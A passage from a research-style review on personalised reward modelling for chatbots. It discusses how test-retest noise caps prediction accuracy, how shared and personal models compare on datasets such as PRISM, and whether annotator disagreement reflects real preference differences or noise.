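A model that knew someone's utilities exactly would still make wrong predictions, because people don't always choose the same reply. Suppose a person picks their usual choice in a pair with probability $m$. The best possible prediction is that usual choice, and it is right with probability $m$. If the person answers twice and the errors are independent, the two answers match with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. Write $R$ for the average of this test–retest agreement over many pairs and people. The highest possible accuracy then satisfies

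$$R \;\le\; \text{highest accuracy} \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{2R-1}\big).$$

The upper limit applies when all pairs are equally hard, and the lower limit when people are certain about some pairs and choose at random for the rest. For example, if they are certain about 36% of pairs, their answers match 68% of the time, and the best prediction is right equally often.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat a total of 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of cases. According to the formula, the best possible model would predict between 68% and 80% of such choices. When people had at first called one reply only slightly better, they made the same choice again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), compared with 74% of the other cases.

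The sample is small, so the 95% interval for overall agreement is wide, about 57% to 79%, even ignoring that each person answered several questions. People could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may be ties rather than reversals.

Kirk and colleagues measured consistency within a single session by comparing each participant's ratings of the four conversations with their ranking of them. The ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time and on the order of any two models about 79% of the time. Participants gave both answers within a short time, so they may have remembered the first when giving the second.

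Changing tastes probably don't explain most of the inconsistency over three days. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about what they wanted from a chatbot, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But people with stable general preferences may still be unsure which of two particular replies fits them better.

How much people agree also limits how accurate a shared model can be. The table shows how accurate a perfect shared model and a perfect personal model would be in two hypothetical populations where everyone picks their preferred reply 80% of the time.

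| Share of people who prefer the same reply in each pair | Perfect shared model | Perfect personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 80% |
| 75% | 65% | 80% |

Shared models achieve roughly 64% accuracy on PRISM. In the second population, that would be close to the best a shared model could do, and personal data could raise accuracy by up to 15 points. In the first population, it would mean that the model was missing qualities that nearly everyone values, and a better shared model could raise accuracy by ten points without any personal data.

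Increasing size alone still improves shared models. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained one on pooled PRISM answers that reached 64.0% accuracy on 278 people it hadn't seen, about three points better than a similar model with one fourteenth as many parameters. It would therefore be premature to attribute the remaining 36 points to a lack of personal data. A developer would first need a shared model close to the best accuracy any shared model could reach, and an estimate of how much of the remaining error is noise. Measuring that limit requires many people to judge the same pair, and measuring the limit for personalised models requires individuals to judge the same pair more than once.

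### Equal predictions from different utilities

Even a model at the accuracy ceiling might have the wrong utilities, because accuracy depends only on which reply in each pair gets the higher score. If one model gives replies A, B and C scores of 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 3, 1 and 0, both models predict the same choice in every pair. But the first scores imply that B is better than an even chance of A or C, and the second imply that it is worse. If a developer uses the scores to train a language model with the KL penalty from earlier sections, $\lambda = 1$ and a reference model that writes all three replies equally often, the trained model writes B 26% of the time with the first scores and 11% with the second.

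Raj's experiment shows this with real data. For each PRISM participant, he fitted a line that converts the shared model's reward into that person's rating on the 100-point scale, applying shrinkage to the slope and offset. The typical error in predicted ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everyone and 23.3 with individual lines. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with both, because multiplying all of a person's rewards by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change their order.

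Most of the improvement in predicting ratings came from the offsets, and this part appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards. The offsets reflect that some people give higher ratings than others, which has no effect on their choices between replies. The slopes are more useful to an analyst, but a steep slope may mean that a person cares more or only that they use more of the rating scale.

A developer can learn more by checking the predicted probabilities as well as the predicted choices. With enough answers, this would distinguish the two sets of scores for A, B and C, since the first predicts that B beats C 88% of the time and the second 73%. In Raj's data, the personal lines improved the average log loss on held-out pairs by 5.7% without changing accuracy, and most of the improvement came from a minority of people. However, even exact probabilities wouldn't separate a person's utilities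 from their noise scale.

A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee better replies. Raj cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues that compared reward models on a personalised benchmark. It found a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 between a reward model's accuracy and the accuracy of the language model trained with it.

### Limited disagreement or unsuitable data

The gains may be small because people mostly agree about chatbot replies and much of the apparent disagreement is noise. The retest results support this, since people often reverse their slight preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that depend on how the question is asked, and some reflect no preference at all. If someone had no preference between two replies, collecting more of their answers wouldn't help predict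 the next one.

The results from participants who returned for Kirk and colleagues' study also support this view. PRISM focuses on topics people disagree about, and the returning participants were judging models trained on their own answers. If large differences in taste had been easy to find, the personal model should have clearly beaten the pooled one.

Defenders of personalisation can reply that the data were unsuitable. About four answers in the PRISM tests are too few to estimate several weights, and the replies people chose between may not differ in ways that people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues tested the second point by replacing the human choices with those of GPT-4o, which they told to favour one kind of value, such as traditional or secular. They then trained language models on these choices.

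Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original replies expressed the chosen value hardly more than before, and won close to half of their comparisons against the untuned model. Models fine-tuned on four deliberately different replies to each prompt, all written by one language model, won about 70–90%. The same judge chose the preferred replies in both cases, so inconsistent annotators can't explain the difference. PRISM's replies were too similar for the training methods to learn the preference.

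Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found large differences in the values they preferred in chatbot replies. The researchers had written the options to represent opposite values. Replies from 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. But some of the differences between people may be noise. If the researchers divided the prompts evenly between the two main value dimensions, each person's score on a dimension was an average over about seven prompts. If people chose at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some would look traditional and others secular. Checking whether a person's score on half of the prompts predicts their score on the other half would distinguish real differences in values from noise.

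The claim that more answers per person would produce large gains has less support. On Reddit TLDR, 50 answers from each new person raised accuracy by at most 1.3 points when all methods used the same pretrained features. Personal taste may matter little for summaries, and the 40 workers are a narrow sample. Existing personal methods also didn't beat a shared model when Ryan and colleagues selected contested PRISM pairs, though language models had decided which pairs were contested.

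Overall, the results suggest that PRISM hides some real disagreement because its replies are too alike. They don't show how much accuracy personal data would add if the replies differed more. Community Alignment is better suited to measuring this because it has contrasting replies, more answers from each person and many annotators for the same prompts. If some of its annotators judged a sample of the same replies again a few days later, developers could estimate how much of the disagreement is noise.
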